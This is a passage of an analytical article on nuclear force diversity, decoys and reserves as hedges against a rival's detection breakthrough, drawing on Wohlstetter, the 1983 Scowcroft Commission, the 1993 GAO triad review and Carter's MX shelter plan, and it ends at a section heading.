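# Varied nuclear forces as insurance against an unforeseen detection breakthrough

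## What a retaliatory force must survive, and what it means to hedge

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would survive the attack, so nuclear-armed states spend heavily to protect their missiles, submarines and bombers. They bury weapons in concrete, hide them, or plan to get them into the air before the enemy's warheads arrive. But a rival may one day achieve a detection breakthrough, a new ability to locate hidden weapons, using a sensor or a method of analysis that nobody has yet imagined. The rival could then attempt a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a state's nuclear forces before that state can use them.

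Many states insure against an unforeseen detection breakthrough by keeping several kinds of nuclear force, adding decoys, or holding weapons back. A hedge is a capability that a state keeps because another might fail in a way nobody can now predict. Most of the reasoning behind these hedges dates from the Cold War, when a rival's scientists were humans working at a human pace. A newer question is whether the hedges would hold against a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Such a system might find unexpected weaknesses in several kinds of force at about the same time.

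### Striking second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that two nuclear-armed states would not deter each other more or less automatically, as many Western writers in the 1950s believed. Deterrence, he wrote, required "a capability to strike second", which means being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The number of weapons a state owns before the attack is a poor guide to whether it could do this. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the Air Force dispersed the bombers to ten heavily sheltered points, the chance of a bomber surviving the attack would be around one in a million.

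Survival was also only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force must

1. operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get past fighters and missile defences;
6. destroy its targets despite any shelters.

A weapon that fails at any one of these six hurdles contributes nothing. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) reprinted in part, reduced the requirement to two conditions: enough retaliatory forces must survive a first strike, and they must then penetrate the attacker's defences. A detection breakthrough would affect the second of the six hurdles. The third matters almost as much, because it depends on command and control, meaning the people, warning systems and communications through which a launch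 order is made and delivered.

The attacker's problem is harder in one respect, since it has to destroy nearly everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reproduces American declarations for 2022 that work out to roughly 90 warheads per deployed missile submarine. An attacker that sank all but one of those submarines could still lose dozens of cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and his co-author Nikita Lalwani said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the attacker must find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same moment, and cannot rehearse the operation against the real targets. The defender therefore needs the attacker to be uncertain of destroying all its weapons, even if the defender is not itself certain that they would survive.

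Wohlstetter warned that this argument depends on the attacker being in doubt. An attacker can study its victim for years and choose to strike when its own uncertainty is smallest. A defender gains no protection from being unsure how accurate its rival's missiles are or how good its sensors are. A secret detection breakthrough is dangerous because it would remove the attacker's doubt while leaving the defender as confident as before.

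How much doubt about success it takes to deter a disarming strike depends on the circumstances. Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a comparison of risks. Leaders who would never gamble on such a strike in calm times might consider one if they faced defeat in a war or believed the other side was about to strike first.

### How each leg survives

Strategists call each kind of nuclear force a leg. A state with land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers has a triad; a state with two of these has a dyad, and a state with one has a monad. The United States has kept a triad since the early 1960s, at first largely because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Each leg depends on a different method to survive an attack.

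**Silos** are reinforced underground launch tubes whose locations rivals know. They survive by hardness, because only a very close hit will destroy the missile inside, and by numbers, because the attacker must strike each silo separately. The United States deploys 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos. Hardness offers much less protection than it did during the Cold War. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now.

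If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 400 silos, about 364 silos would survive at the 1985 figure and about 40 at the modern one. If the second warhead's chance of missing is independent of the first's, firing two at each silo would reduce the 40 to about four. Even after using 800 warheads, the attacker would have less than a 2 percent chance of destroying every silo. But a Minuteman now carries a single warhead, so four surviving missiles would be a much weaker reply than one surviving submarine could give. Silo missiles can also escape destruction by launching before the attack lands. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists suppressing this "launch on warning" among the things a disarming attacker must achieve. But a leader who relies on it may have to decide within minutes, on the evidence of sensors alone.

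**Mobile launchers** are large trucks that carry missiles. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. According to Winter-Levy, this is because Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their roads. The trucks survive by hiding in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and by moving in short bursts at night or under cloud. They have little physical protection, so a rival that knew their accurate, current positions could easily destroy them.

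**Submarines** depend on concealment more completely than any other leg. Seawater blocks radar almost entirely, so a searcher has to rely mostly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean is full of other noise. Engineers also make the boats as quiet as they can. Sound is one example of a signature, an observable trace, such as noise, heat, weight or radio emission, that gives a weapon away. The leg's weakness is its small number of boats. The United States has 14, some of them in port or overhaul at any time, and the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* points out that submarines at their bases, like bombers at theirs, are exposed to a surprise attack. *Pruning the Nuclear Triad?* (Reif and Sharp, 2013) concludes that an enemy that could locate the submarines on patrol might destroy the whole force by striking a few points.

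**Bombers** on the ground are easy to destroy, and their locations are known. American nuclear bombers use three bases, in Louisiana, Missouri and North Dakota. They survive by taking off on warning, and a government can recall them if the warning proves false, which it cannot do with a missile. During the Cold War crews stood by aircraft that were ready to take off at once, and the United States has at times flown continuous patrols, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Patrols are costly. Wohlstetter found that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and often without bombs, although many people in 1958 believed that a third of the bomber force was always in the air and armed. He thought that bombers on alert deep inside a radar network would do well against an attack by enemy aircraft, much less well against intercontinental missiles, and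 badly against missiles from submarines close to shore, which leave very little time.

A detection breakthrough would seriously and directly threaten only some of these forces. Submarines and mobile launchers could lose nearly all their protection. Silos would lose none, since their positions were never secret, and bombers at base would be about as vulnerable as before. A force's leg also doesn't determine how it survives. Russia's silos and missile trucks both belong to the land-based leg, yet they could fail for quite separate reasons. The trucks depend on hiding, as submarines do, even though submarines belong to a different leg.

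### Redundancy, diversity, decoys and reserves

Lieber and Press name three strategies of survival in their Belfer Center brief: hardening, concealment and redundancy. They include "diverse and large forces" under redundancy, but size and variety protect against different things. It is natural to group them because the superpowers acquired both together. By the mid-1960s, as Lieber and Press wrote in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, large arsenals on diverse delivery systems had made a disarming strike impossible for either side. Decoys and reserves, which governments often count as part of the same insurance, protect against yet other things.

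Redundancy, in the narrow sense, means having more of the same weapon. It works well when chance affects each weapon separately, as when a missile fails to ignite or an enemy warhead misses. It does little once a rival can locate every weapon of that type. A new sensor that reveals submarines would find the twentieth as readily as the first. Extra submarines would still force the attacker to spend more time and money finding and sinking them, but they may cost the defender more than they cost the attacker. Wohlstetter compared a bomber squadron that cost about half a billion dollars over five years with the sixteen-million-dollar missile that could destroy it on the ground. After allowing for misses, he put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

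A diverse force has weapons of different kinds, so if one kind becomes easy to find, another that survives by a different method can still retaliate. This works only if the weapons differ in the property that fails. When the United States began its first intercontinental missile, Atlas, it also developed a second, Titan, in case Atlas did not work. *A brief history of the nuclear triad* (Alex Wellerstein, 2016) describes the duplication as deliberate. Titan was a sensible hedge against a faulty rocket design, but not against more accurate Soviet missiles, which would threaten both rockets at their launch sites.

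A decoy is an object or empty site made to look like a real weapon or its hiding place. Decoys make the attacker waste weapons or doubt its sensors, and they can be cheap. Winter-Levy mentions recordings of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker. An empty silo can also serve as a decoy. The United States kept 450 silos after it reduced its deployed missiles to 400, and an attacker that could not tell which 50 were empty would have to strike all 450. Whether decoys help against a detection breakthrough depends on what the breakthrough detects. A false truck that copies the shape and heat of a real launcher will still fool an attacker with a better camera, but a sensor that detects a property the decoy's designers did not think to copy would expose every decoy of that design at once.

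Reserves come in two forms. A withheld force consists of deployed weapons that a state keeps back from its first retaliation for later use. Reserve warheads are stored warheads that crews could later load onto missiles or bombers. Neither form restores a leg that a rival can already detect. Withheld weapons of the exposed type are exposed too, and they have to stay hidden longer than weapons fired at once. Reserve warheads can make up for a lost leg by adding to the firepower of the others, but only if the state has other legs with room to carry them and learns of the breakthrough months or years before an attack.

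If an adversary can suddenly locate an entire type of weapon, only diversity among these measures can be expected to leave a substantial force intact at that moment. Decoys may also do so if they happen to reproduce the signature the new method detects.

### Known threats and undiscovered ones

American officials have used the word "hedge" for several purposes. The Center for Global Security Research (2024) traces the term to the Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy. The United States was then leading in nuclear reductions but kept the means to rebuild its forces in case Russia turned away from democracy and became threatening again. By 2010 the Obama administration recognised technological, geopolitical and operational uncertainty as separate reasons to hedge. Technological surprise, unlike a Russian reversal, includes dangers that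 planners cannot describe in advance.

Planners can prepare specifically for a known threat. If a navy learns that a rival is listening for the hum of a particular pump, its engineers can quieten the pump. If a rival's missiles become more accurate, planners can estimate how many silos would survive, as above, and decide whether to harden them, move their own missiles or accept the loss. When a threat is undiscovered, planners have nothing to measure and nothing obvious to fix. The most they can do is keep a second force that would probably not share the first one's weakness.

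Experts have a poor record when they rule out such surprises. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told Congress in 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead would be impossible for many years. The United States and the Soviet Union both had intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate in physics who had done military research during the war, wrote in a 1956 book that it was "fairly safe to disregard" the possibility of a secret invention that overturned the military situation. He also called it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later, Wohlstetter reported that such warheads were on their way and that their existence had been a secret when Blackett's book appeared.

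Assurances about submarines should be read in a similar way. Reif and Sharp cite a 1993 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that no current or long-term technology appeared likely to make submerged missile submarines easier to detect. The finding may well have been right about the methods researchers had proposed by then, but it could hardly cover methods nobody had proposed.

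Long service lives make the difficulty worse. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory observe that shipyard workers began building the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. A government that chooses such a submarine is betting that no one else's scientific advances will defeat it for sixty years or more. The three doubt that modifications to existing systems could keep up if AI speeds the search for weaknesses. They extend the old case for diversity to more kinds of weapon, favouring a wide range of additional systems that lack the present deterrent's "defeat mechanisms", but concede that this could provoke an arms race.

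### The arithmetic of three legs

A numerical example shows the appeal of that case. Suppose each leg has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden weakness that would let a rival destroy the whole leg, and that any such weaknesses all come to light in the same period. The 10 percent is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the true figure. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that all three legs fail is the product of their separate chances, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

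| Legs | Chance that all fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One (monad) | 10% | 10% |
| Two (dyad) | 1% | 19% |
| Three (triad) | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Each added leg makes total failure ten times less likely but makes the failure of at least one leg more likely, so a state with a triad should expect such failures more often than a state with a monad. It can still retaliate if the surviving legs are strong enough to do so on their own. Doubling the number of submarines in a monad, by contrast, leaves the chance of total failure at 10 percent, because the new boats have the same hidden weakness as the old.

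The table assumes that fatal weaknesses are independent, meaning that even if a rival learned to find the submarines, the silos and the bombers would each still have a 10 percent chance of a fatal weakness. Nothing in the calculation justifies this assumption. A single advance might make several legs vulnerable at once. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may expose both mobile missiles and submarines.

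## The American triad and the 1983 commission that defended it

The United States acquired the three legs of its triad in the 1950s and early 1960s from separate programmes, run by military services that were competing for money. It did not choose them in the expectation that their weaknesses would be independent, and officials worked out most of the hedging rationale afterwards. In April 1983, a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, gave an unusually full statement of that rationale.

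### Three programmes before there was a triad

Bombers were the first part of the triad. Most of the officers who rose to run the Air Force were bomber men, and they saw little merit in a weapon without a pilot. Wellerstein recounts that as late as 1949 the National Security Council gave ballistic missiles no research priority. The hydrogen bomb changed this, because a missile with such a powerful warhead could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. The Air Force began a full-scale intercontinental missile programme in 1954. The Navy at first had to share a missile with the Army, then broke away in 1956 to develop Polaris, which was small enough for a submarine. President Eisenhower had meant to keep the best two of the competing missile programmes and cancel the rest, but after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, he felt obliged to produce all six.

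*The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, traces much of this rivalry to budgets. Between 1954 and 1960 the Air Force's share of military spending rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 percent. Some admirals wanted Polaris to replace a large part of the bomber force because submarines were much harder to find. Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer, declined to push for this: "We do not propose to take over someone else's function." Once each service had a secure share of the budget in the 1960s, the services stopped criticizing each other's weapons. Air Force leaders adopted the word "triad" in the early 1970s, apparently to explain why the country still needed a manned bomber.

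The US defence budget reflected a form of hedging before the word appeared in it. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, calculated how much explosive power the United States would need to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, and set that amount as a ceiling for each leg of the triad. This makes sense if only one leg might survive. But Friedman and colleagues note that McNamara did not explain that assumption, and that the result conveniently matched the forces he already planned to buy.

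Three legs acquired for poor reasons can still be a good hedge, as Polaris soon showed. Its first warheads contained a strip of cadmium tape to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and a motor would pull the tape out before use. In 1963, three years after the missile entered service, the Navy learned that the tape corroded inside the warhead and would probably snap. By one estimate that Wellerstein reports, 75 percent of the warheads would not have detonated. Even if the submarines had survived a Soviet attack, received their orders and fired, most of their warheads would have failed at the last of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. Bombers and land-based missiles carried different warheads, so they were a hedge against this defect, which involved no Soviet discovery.

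### Why the commission wanted three legs

By the early 1980s the land-based leg seemed to be in serious trouble. Scowcroft's group, formally the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), judged that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of America's 1,047 missile silos with only part of its own land-based force. President Reagan wanted to deploy the MX, a new missile that weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten warheads. He had rejected President Carter's plan to move the missiles among many shelters. He proposed instead to pack new silos closely together, so that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving after them, a plan critics called "dunce pack". According to Miller's *Leaning on Scowcroft* (1983), the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 in December 1982 against paying for MX production. Reagan appointed the commission the next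 month to find an acceptable way of basing the missile.

The commission first argued for having several legs, partly because each can do things the others cannot. Submarines can wait under water for months, for instance, and commanders can recall bombers. Those abilities would be useful even if nobody feared a breakthrough. Three other arguments concerned survival.

The most familiar argument is that each leg compensates for weaknesses in the others. According to the commission, confidence in land-based missiles had eased earlier worries about bombers, and submarines and bombers made the new threat to silos much less serious. The commission also thought it unwise to depend so heavily on submarines that the United States could not offset a future Soviet breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare (finding and sinking submarines).

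In the same paragraph of the report, the commission made a second argument, about the likelihood of a breakthrough rather than its consequences. If the United States relied on one or two legs, the Soviet Union could concentrate its research on defeating them. The commission expected that both the Soviet incentive to do this and the potential gains would be "sharply increased".

The earlier arithmetic can show how much this might matter. Suppose a third of the rival's research budget buys a 10 percent chance of finding a fatal weakness in one leg. Against a triad, the rival spends a third on each leg and has a 0.1 percent chance of defeating all three, as before. Against a monad, it can spend the whole budget on one leg. If that amounts to three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. The monad is then about 270 times as likely to fail as the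 triad, compared with 100 times in the simpler calculation.

These figures are invented and simplify real research, in which spending beyond a certain point may achieve little and one discovery may be useful against two legs. The argument also depends on scientific effort being scarce, which AI researchers might change. Soviet behaviour was at least consistent with the argument. The commission described large programmes against every American leg: accurate missiles that threatened silos, a dense air defence network against bombers, and a growing effort against submarines. No one can know how much more the Soviet Union would have spent on finding submarines if it had faced only submarines.

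### The timing of an attack

The commission's remaining argument concerned the timing of a Soviet attack. Soviet planners would have used land-based missiles against American silos, because only those missiles were accurate and powerful enough to destroy them. They would have used missiles from submarines near the American coast to catch bombers on the ground, because those missiles arrive much sooner. Suppose a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine missile takes 12. The planners could either launch all the missiles at the same time or make all the warheads land at the same time.

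| Minutes after the first launch | If all warheads land together | If all missiles launch together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Soviet land-based missiles take off. American sensors detect them, and bombers on alert start to leave. | Land-based and submarine missiles take off. |
| 12 | Most bombers on alert are in the air. | Submarine warheads hit the bomber bases and destroy many aircraft. |
| 18 | Soviet submarines fire. | Nuclear weapons have exploded on American soil, and the president can order the silo missiles to launch. |
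| 30 | Warheads hit the silos and half-empty bomber bases. | Warheads reach silos that may be empty. |

The bombers would have time to escape if the attacking missiles all landed at once, and the president would have time to fire the silo missiles if they were all launched at once. The commission put the president's time at more than a quarter of an hour. It stressed that firing the silo missiles then would not be launching on warning. The president would be responding to nuclear explosions, which nobody could mistake for a radar fault. Bombers and silo missiles were therefore "more survivable together" than either would have been alone.

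Soviet planners could avoid the dilemma by sending thousands of warheads at the silos without attacking the bomber bases early. There would then be no explosions before the warheads reached the silos, and the president would have to launch on sensor evidence or lose the missiles. The commission acknowledged this possibility in a footnote and relied on the bombers, the submarines and the many uncertainties of such an operation to deter it. That seems reasonable, since the attack would leave most of America's warheads untouched, but it means the timing problem did not protect the silos against every attack.

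The protection was also temporary, because it depended on submarine missiles being too inaccurate to destroy silos. The commission expected those missiles to become a serious threat to hardened targets in the 1990s. A submarine close to shore could then attack silos and bomber bases within the same few minutes. The commission warned that silos might not remain reasonably survivable past the end of the century, even with the rest of the force taken into account.

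A Soviet method of finding submarines would not have solved the timing problem, because the locations of silos and bomber bases were never secret. Even without its submarines, the United States would have had two legs that were hard to destroy together. But on this argument those two legs also depend on each other, so their chances of failure cannot be multiplied as though they were independent. If Soviet forces found another way to neutralise the bombers, they would no longer need to strike the bases early, and the silos would lose the warning those explosions gave.

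### New missiles in vulnerable silos

After defending the triad, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, whose growing vulnerability had caused the dispute. Steven Miller, then at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, criticised the plan within weeks. He argued that the commission had called land-based missiles a hedge in case submarines became vulnerable, then undermined this argument by concluding that submarines would stay highly survivable for a long time. He added that the case for keeping land-based missiles did not justify buying the MX in particular.

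The first of these criticisms is the weaker. People insure against events they consider unlikely, and a government can, without contradiction, expect its submarines to be safe "for a long time" and still want other nuclear forces in case it is wrong. How much it should pay for them is a fair question.

Miller's point about the MX is much harder to answer. The commission gave many reasons for deploying the missile. It would encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate and would show national resolve after the government had spent $5 billion on it. It could destroy hardened Soviet targets, replace ageing missiles and carry enough decoys to get through a future missile defence. A rocket of that size could also put satellites into orbit. None of these reasons was that the MX would survive if the Soviet Union learned to find submarines. The commission gave the hedging role to land-based missiles in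 general and, for the long term, to a different missile. Miller also attributed to the commission the view that existing missiles could hedge just as well without the MX. The report does not contain that statement, although its case for the MX gives no reason to disagree.

Defenders of the plan could point to a principle in the commission's report, which had appeared before Miller wrote. The commission held that the legs "should be assessed collectively and not in isolation", so a leg could contribute a great deal to deterrence even if it depended partly on another to survive. This is a good answer to people who counted vulnerable silos and concluded that the United States was open to a disarming strike.

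The collective argument is less convincing as a case for a hedge, because a hedge has to work after something else has failed. It covers the loss of one leg fairly well but the loss of two rather badly. If the submarines became easy to find, the silo missiles would still benefit from the attacker's timing problem and would be a partial replacement. If the bombers failed as well, or if the attacker struck only the silos, the missiles could survive only by launching on warning or through the strength of their silos, which the commission expected to become inadequate.

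The MX also made each silo a more tempting target. An attacker that fired two warheads at each of 100 MX silos would use 200 warheads and might destroy 1,000. If the United States put the same 1,000 warheads on single-warhead missiles in separate silos, the attacker would need 2,000 warheads to fire two at each silo.

### A smaller missile and a smaller submarine

The other missile in the commission's programme would weigh about 15 tons and carry one warhead. Engineers would start designing it immediately, and the first missiles would enter service in the early 1990s. The commission had not required the MX to be survivable on its own, but it hoped that the small missile force would be highly survivable "even when viewed in isolation" and could therefore serve as a hedge for the submarines.

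A 15-ton missile could go into a hardened silo or onto a hardened vehicle, and the commission liked the idea of doing both. The Soviet Union would need accurate or very powerful warheads to destroy the silos. To destroy vehicles it could not locate, it would have to either bombard large areas, using several warheads for each vehicle it hoped to destroy, or develop much better intelligence. A breakthrough in locating vehicles would remove the need to bombard large areas but would not make the silos more vulnerable. The proposal would have added diversity within a single leg of the triad, which a count of the legs does not show.

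The whole land-based programme would cost $19.9 billion over five years in 1982 dollars, with $14.6 billion for the MX and $5.3 billion for the small missile. Reagan's closely spaced silos would have cost $22.9 billion. The comparison somewhat understates the plan's full cost, since most spending on the small missile would come later. The commission did not try to estimate that spending because nobody had decided how many missiles to build or where to put them.

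The commission had a similar worry about submarines. It expected the fleet to eventually consist of a few large boats with around 200 warheads each, making each boat at sea an extremely valuable target. It therefore recommended research on smaller submarines with fewer missiles each. More boats alone would only have added redundancy. The commission seems to have seen that this was not enough, since it also wanted the new boats to present "radically different problems" to an attacker, though it did not describe what the differences would be.

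The United States could put off building these submarines, but designers would do enough work for the government to build them quickly if Soviet anti-submarine research made progress. This hedge is cheap, but it works only if the government learns of the progress early enough, since a shipyard needs years to deliver a submarine.

Neither proposal produced a weapon. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the small missile, along with a plan to put the MX on trains (Chelimsky 1993, *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*), and the Navy kept its large Trident submarines. Miller had warned of something like this in 1983, when he wrote that critics were accepting the MX in exchange for a small missile that was ten years away and that the Pentagon did not much want. The United States did deploy the MX, under the name Peacekeeper, although it had the weakest claim of any part of the commission's missile programme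 to be a hedge against a breakthrough in submarine detection. The small missile had been designed for that purpose.

### What the auditors found in 1993

The commission assumed that a threat to submarines was worth insuring against, without settling how large it was. A decade later, the General Accounting Office examined that question in a study of all three legs. Its staff compared weapons by their 30-year cost and seven measures of effectiveness, including survivability, accuracy and communications. They drew on about 250 technical reports and more than 200 major interviews, according to *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' record of a June 1993 hearing. They found no comparable study by the Defense Department in at least three decades.

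Eleanor Chelimsky, who was in charge of the evaluation, told the senators that officials had overstated the threat to submarines. She said they had often used "unsubstantiated" claims about coming breakthroughs in Soviet detection to justify expensive new weapons in the other legs as a hedge. The tests her staff reviewed showed that submerged submarines were even harder to detect than people generally believed. The assurance about detection technology that Reif and Sharp cite comes from this study. Chelimsky (1992) had given it in September 1992, in *Unclassified Summary Statement on the GAO Triad Project*, without the cautious word "appear". She also made the remarkable claim in her testimony that the fleet's survival would not be in question even if a technology for detecting submarines did exist. Much of the data behind the study was classified.

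Chelimsky reported that the Defense Department had rarely if ever understated a Soviet threat and had greatly overstated most of them, which may be the most telling finding in the study. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, so this pattern is good evidence that officials invoked technological surprise more readily than the intelligence justified. It is much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a department that exaggerates every threat it knows about can still overlook one it doesn't know about.

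The auditors treated the danger to silos the same way. They found that warnings of a "window of vulnerability" relied on the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy and reliability, and left out the bombers and submarines that would retaliate for an attack on the silos. The auditors were applying the commission's own principle of judging the legs together, but they used it to argue against buying new weapons. At the Senate hearing, Chelimsky complained that officials constantly praised the way the legs supported each other, then forgot about it whenever they had a new weapon to justify.

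On balance, Chelimsky's staff rated the submarines the strongest and most cost-effective leg. Their new missile, the Trident D-5, was about as accurate as the Peacekeeper, and orders reached submarines about as quickly and reliably as they reached silos. The new B-2 bomber would cost two and a half to five times as much as a Trident for each warhead that arrived on target. But Chelimsky did not propose abolishing a leg. She considered bombers an important stabilising influence because a government can recall them and could hardly use them for a surprise attack.

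William Perry, a former member of the Scowcroft Commission who was now deputy defence secretary, answered for the Defense Department. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the study was careful and objective, but he rejected cost per arriving warhead as a basis for choosing the mix of legs. The purpose of the force was deterrence, he said, and delivering warheads was only a means to it. For example, a pending treaty would limit the United States to 1,750 warheads on submarines, and the cheapest way to field them was to stop all construction and keep about nine boats. That would leave only two submarines on patrol in each ocean, and the cost per warhead would not reflect the danger of relying on so few.

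Perry's objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the country needed three legs, since it could equally support having more submarines. His example does show that the expected number of arriving warheads is a poor measure of the risk of rare failures that would destroy the whole force at once, which are the failures a hedge is meant to cover.

### The case for submarines alone

Within about a year, officials in Perry's department were considering a force nearly as small as the one in his example. During the Clinton administration's first Nuclear Posture Review, a group under Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defence, developed options that eliminated bombers and land-based missiles. Friedman and colleagues describe one with as few as ten submarines, each carrying 24 missiles with six warheads per missile, or 1,440 warheads in all. Carter worried more about accidents and poor control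 of Russian weapons than about a deliberate attack. The military services and their supporters in Congress opposed the idea. The commander of American nuclear forces testified that land-based missiles were necessary, four senators wrote to the president in support of all three legs, and the administration dropped the proposal.

The Cato paper revived it in 2013. Friedman and colleagues estimated that a force based only on submarines would eventually save about $20 billion a year. They accepted that a dyad of submarines and land-based missiles would be easier to achieve politically, but it would save less. Their answer to the fear of a breakthrough had several parts:

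- Commentators had warned since the 1960s that American submarines would soon be vulnerable, and it had not happened, even against a Soviet Union that was working hard on the problem.
- An enemy would have to find and disable every submarine at sea, and be nearly certain of doing so, because a single survivor could cause mass destruction.
- Progress towards such an ability would probably be gradual and visible to American intelligence, so the United States would have time to restore another leg.
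- If people were still worried, the government could keep a few nuclear cruise missiles or bombs at secret locations, which would cost far less than a full second leg.

The first two points are strong against a gradual improvement in known detection methods. They are weaker against a new method that works on every boat, since a dozen submarines of one type are redundant but not diverse. The enemy would know where to look, though it would still need enough weapons in the right places to sink them almost simultaneously.

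Most of the disagreement is about the third point, warning. If detecting submarines required thousands of new sensors on the seabed, American intelligence would have a good chance of noticing them. If it required only a better way of analysing data that a rival already collected, there might be almost nothing to notice. Restoring a leg is also slow. The commission had allowed most of a decade to bring a small missile into service, though not as a crash programme. A country that relied only on submarines would therefore need several years' notice of a breakthrough, whereas one with a triad would keep some retaliatory force even without warning.

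The secret store of weapons is a concession that submarines might need a hedge, and only the price of that hedge is in dispute. Its weakness is that, like the submarines, it would survive by being hidden. The bombs would also need aircraft with somewhere to take off from after the attack.

### The rationale in later posture reviews

Successive administrations have kept all three legs. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration promised an assured ability to retaliate, and its officials cautioned against relying on submarines alone in case of a technical fault or an advance in anti-submarine warfare. Friedman and colleagues objected that the review listed each leg's advantages without explaining why deterrence would fail if one were removed. The first Trump administration returned to the argument about divided research in its 2018 review, warning that removing any leg would let an adversary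 concentrate its resources on defeating the other two. In 2022 the Biden administration removed "hedge against an uncertain future" from the formal roles of nuclear weapons but kept the triad.

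## Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

President Carter's plan for the MX missile, which Reagan rejected before appointing the Scowcroft Commission, relied on decoys to protect the land-based leg. The Air Force would hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so Soviet planners would have to attack every shelter, including thousands that held no missile. American agencies published unusually detailed studies of how the plan was expected to work and how it could fail.

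### One missile for every 23 shelters

The shelters were proposed as an answer to the silo problem that the Scowcroft Commission later faced. Soule and Davison (1979) examined the proposal in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, written for the Congressional Budget Office. If Soviet forces could destroy only half the shelters and did not know which ones held missiles, about half the missiles would survive.

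The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) compares thirty ways of protecting land-based missiles or replacing their silos, including airships, commercial railways and pools of dyed water. Only the MX shelter plan had no negative features by the department's own grading. The final design had 200 missiles and 4,600 concrete shelters, or 23 shelters for each missile, spread over about 5,500 square miles in either Nevada and Utah or Texas and New Mexico. The shelters would be about a mile apart so that one warhead could not destroy two of them. Building the system would cost $33.8 billion in 1980 dollars.

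An enormous truck called a transporter would carry each missile, hidden from view, to its shelter. Every shelter would already contain a simulator, a decoy with the same weight and balance as a missile and its launcher. The transporter would visit all 23 shelters in a group. At one of them the crew would swap the missile for the simulator, and at the others they would pretend to. The missile would then stay there for months, until it needed maintenance and the crew had to repeat the procedure.

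The plan accepted shelters weaker than Minuteman silos in return for concealment. Soule and Davison assumed that a Soviet warhead that worked properly would have a 98 percent chance of destroying its target shelter. Better Soviet accuracy would therefore make little difference, which was an advantage over silos. But if the Soviet Union learned where an MX was, the missile would be easier to destroy than a Minuteman in its silo.

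### Making a decoy match a missile

Engineers called the task of keeping the missiles' locations secret "preservation of location uncertainty". *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, another adviser to Congress, defines the term in its *Acronyms and Glossary* as designing the missile, transporter and shelter so that an outside observer could not work out which shelter held the missile.

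This was difficult because a missile has many signatures. Soule and Davison described how the Air Force proposed to copy them in an early version of the plan with vertical shelters:

| Signature of a real missile | What the decoy or crew would do |
|---|---|
| Weight | Metal rods in the empty shelter would weigh as much as a missile in its canister. |
| Traces of rocket fuel | The decoy would contain chemicals that imitate them. |
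| Radiation from warheads | Transporters would carry nuclear material. |
| Heat and sound of the guidance system | Small generators would produce the same heat and noise. |
| Electricity use | An empty shelter would draw the same current. |
| Messages reporting faults | An empty shelter would send similar signals at random times. |
| Repair visits | Crews would visit empty shelters and behave as if they were making repairs. |

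The Air Force could also weaken a signature instead of copying it, by leaving the guidance system off to reduce heat, neutralising the missile's magnetic field, or shielding the transporter. Shielding has an advantage over copying because a thick concrete wall may block an emission that nobody has thought of. But engineers cannot shield everything. For instance, they cannot hide a missile's weight from a sensor under the road, so they would have to give the decoys the same weight.

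Soule and Davison estimated that a somewhat larger system would cost about $35 billion, including more than $900 million for these countermeasures. Feigned visits would add to the operating costs. Most of the money would go to missiles, concrete and roads, which would be of little use if the countermeasures failed.

### What the government's own studies said about the risk

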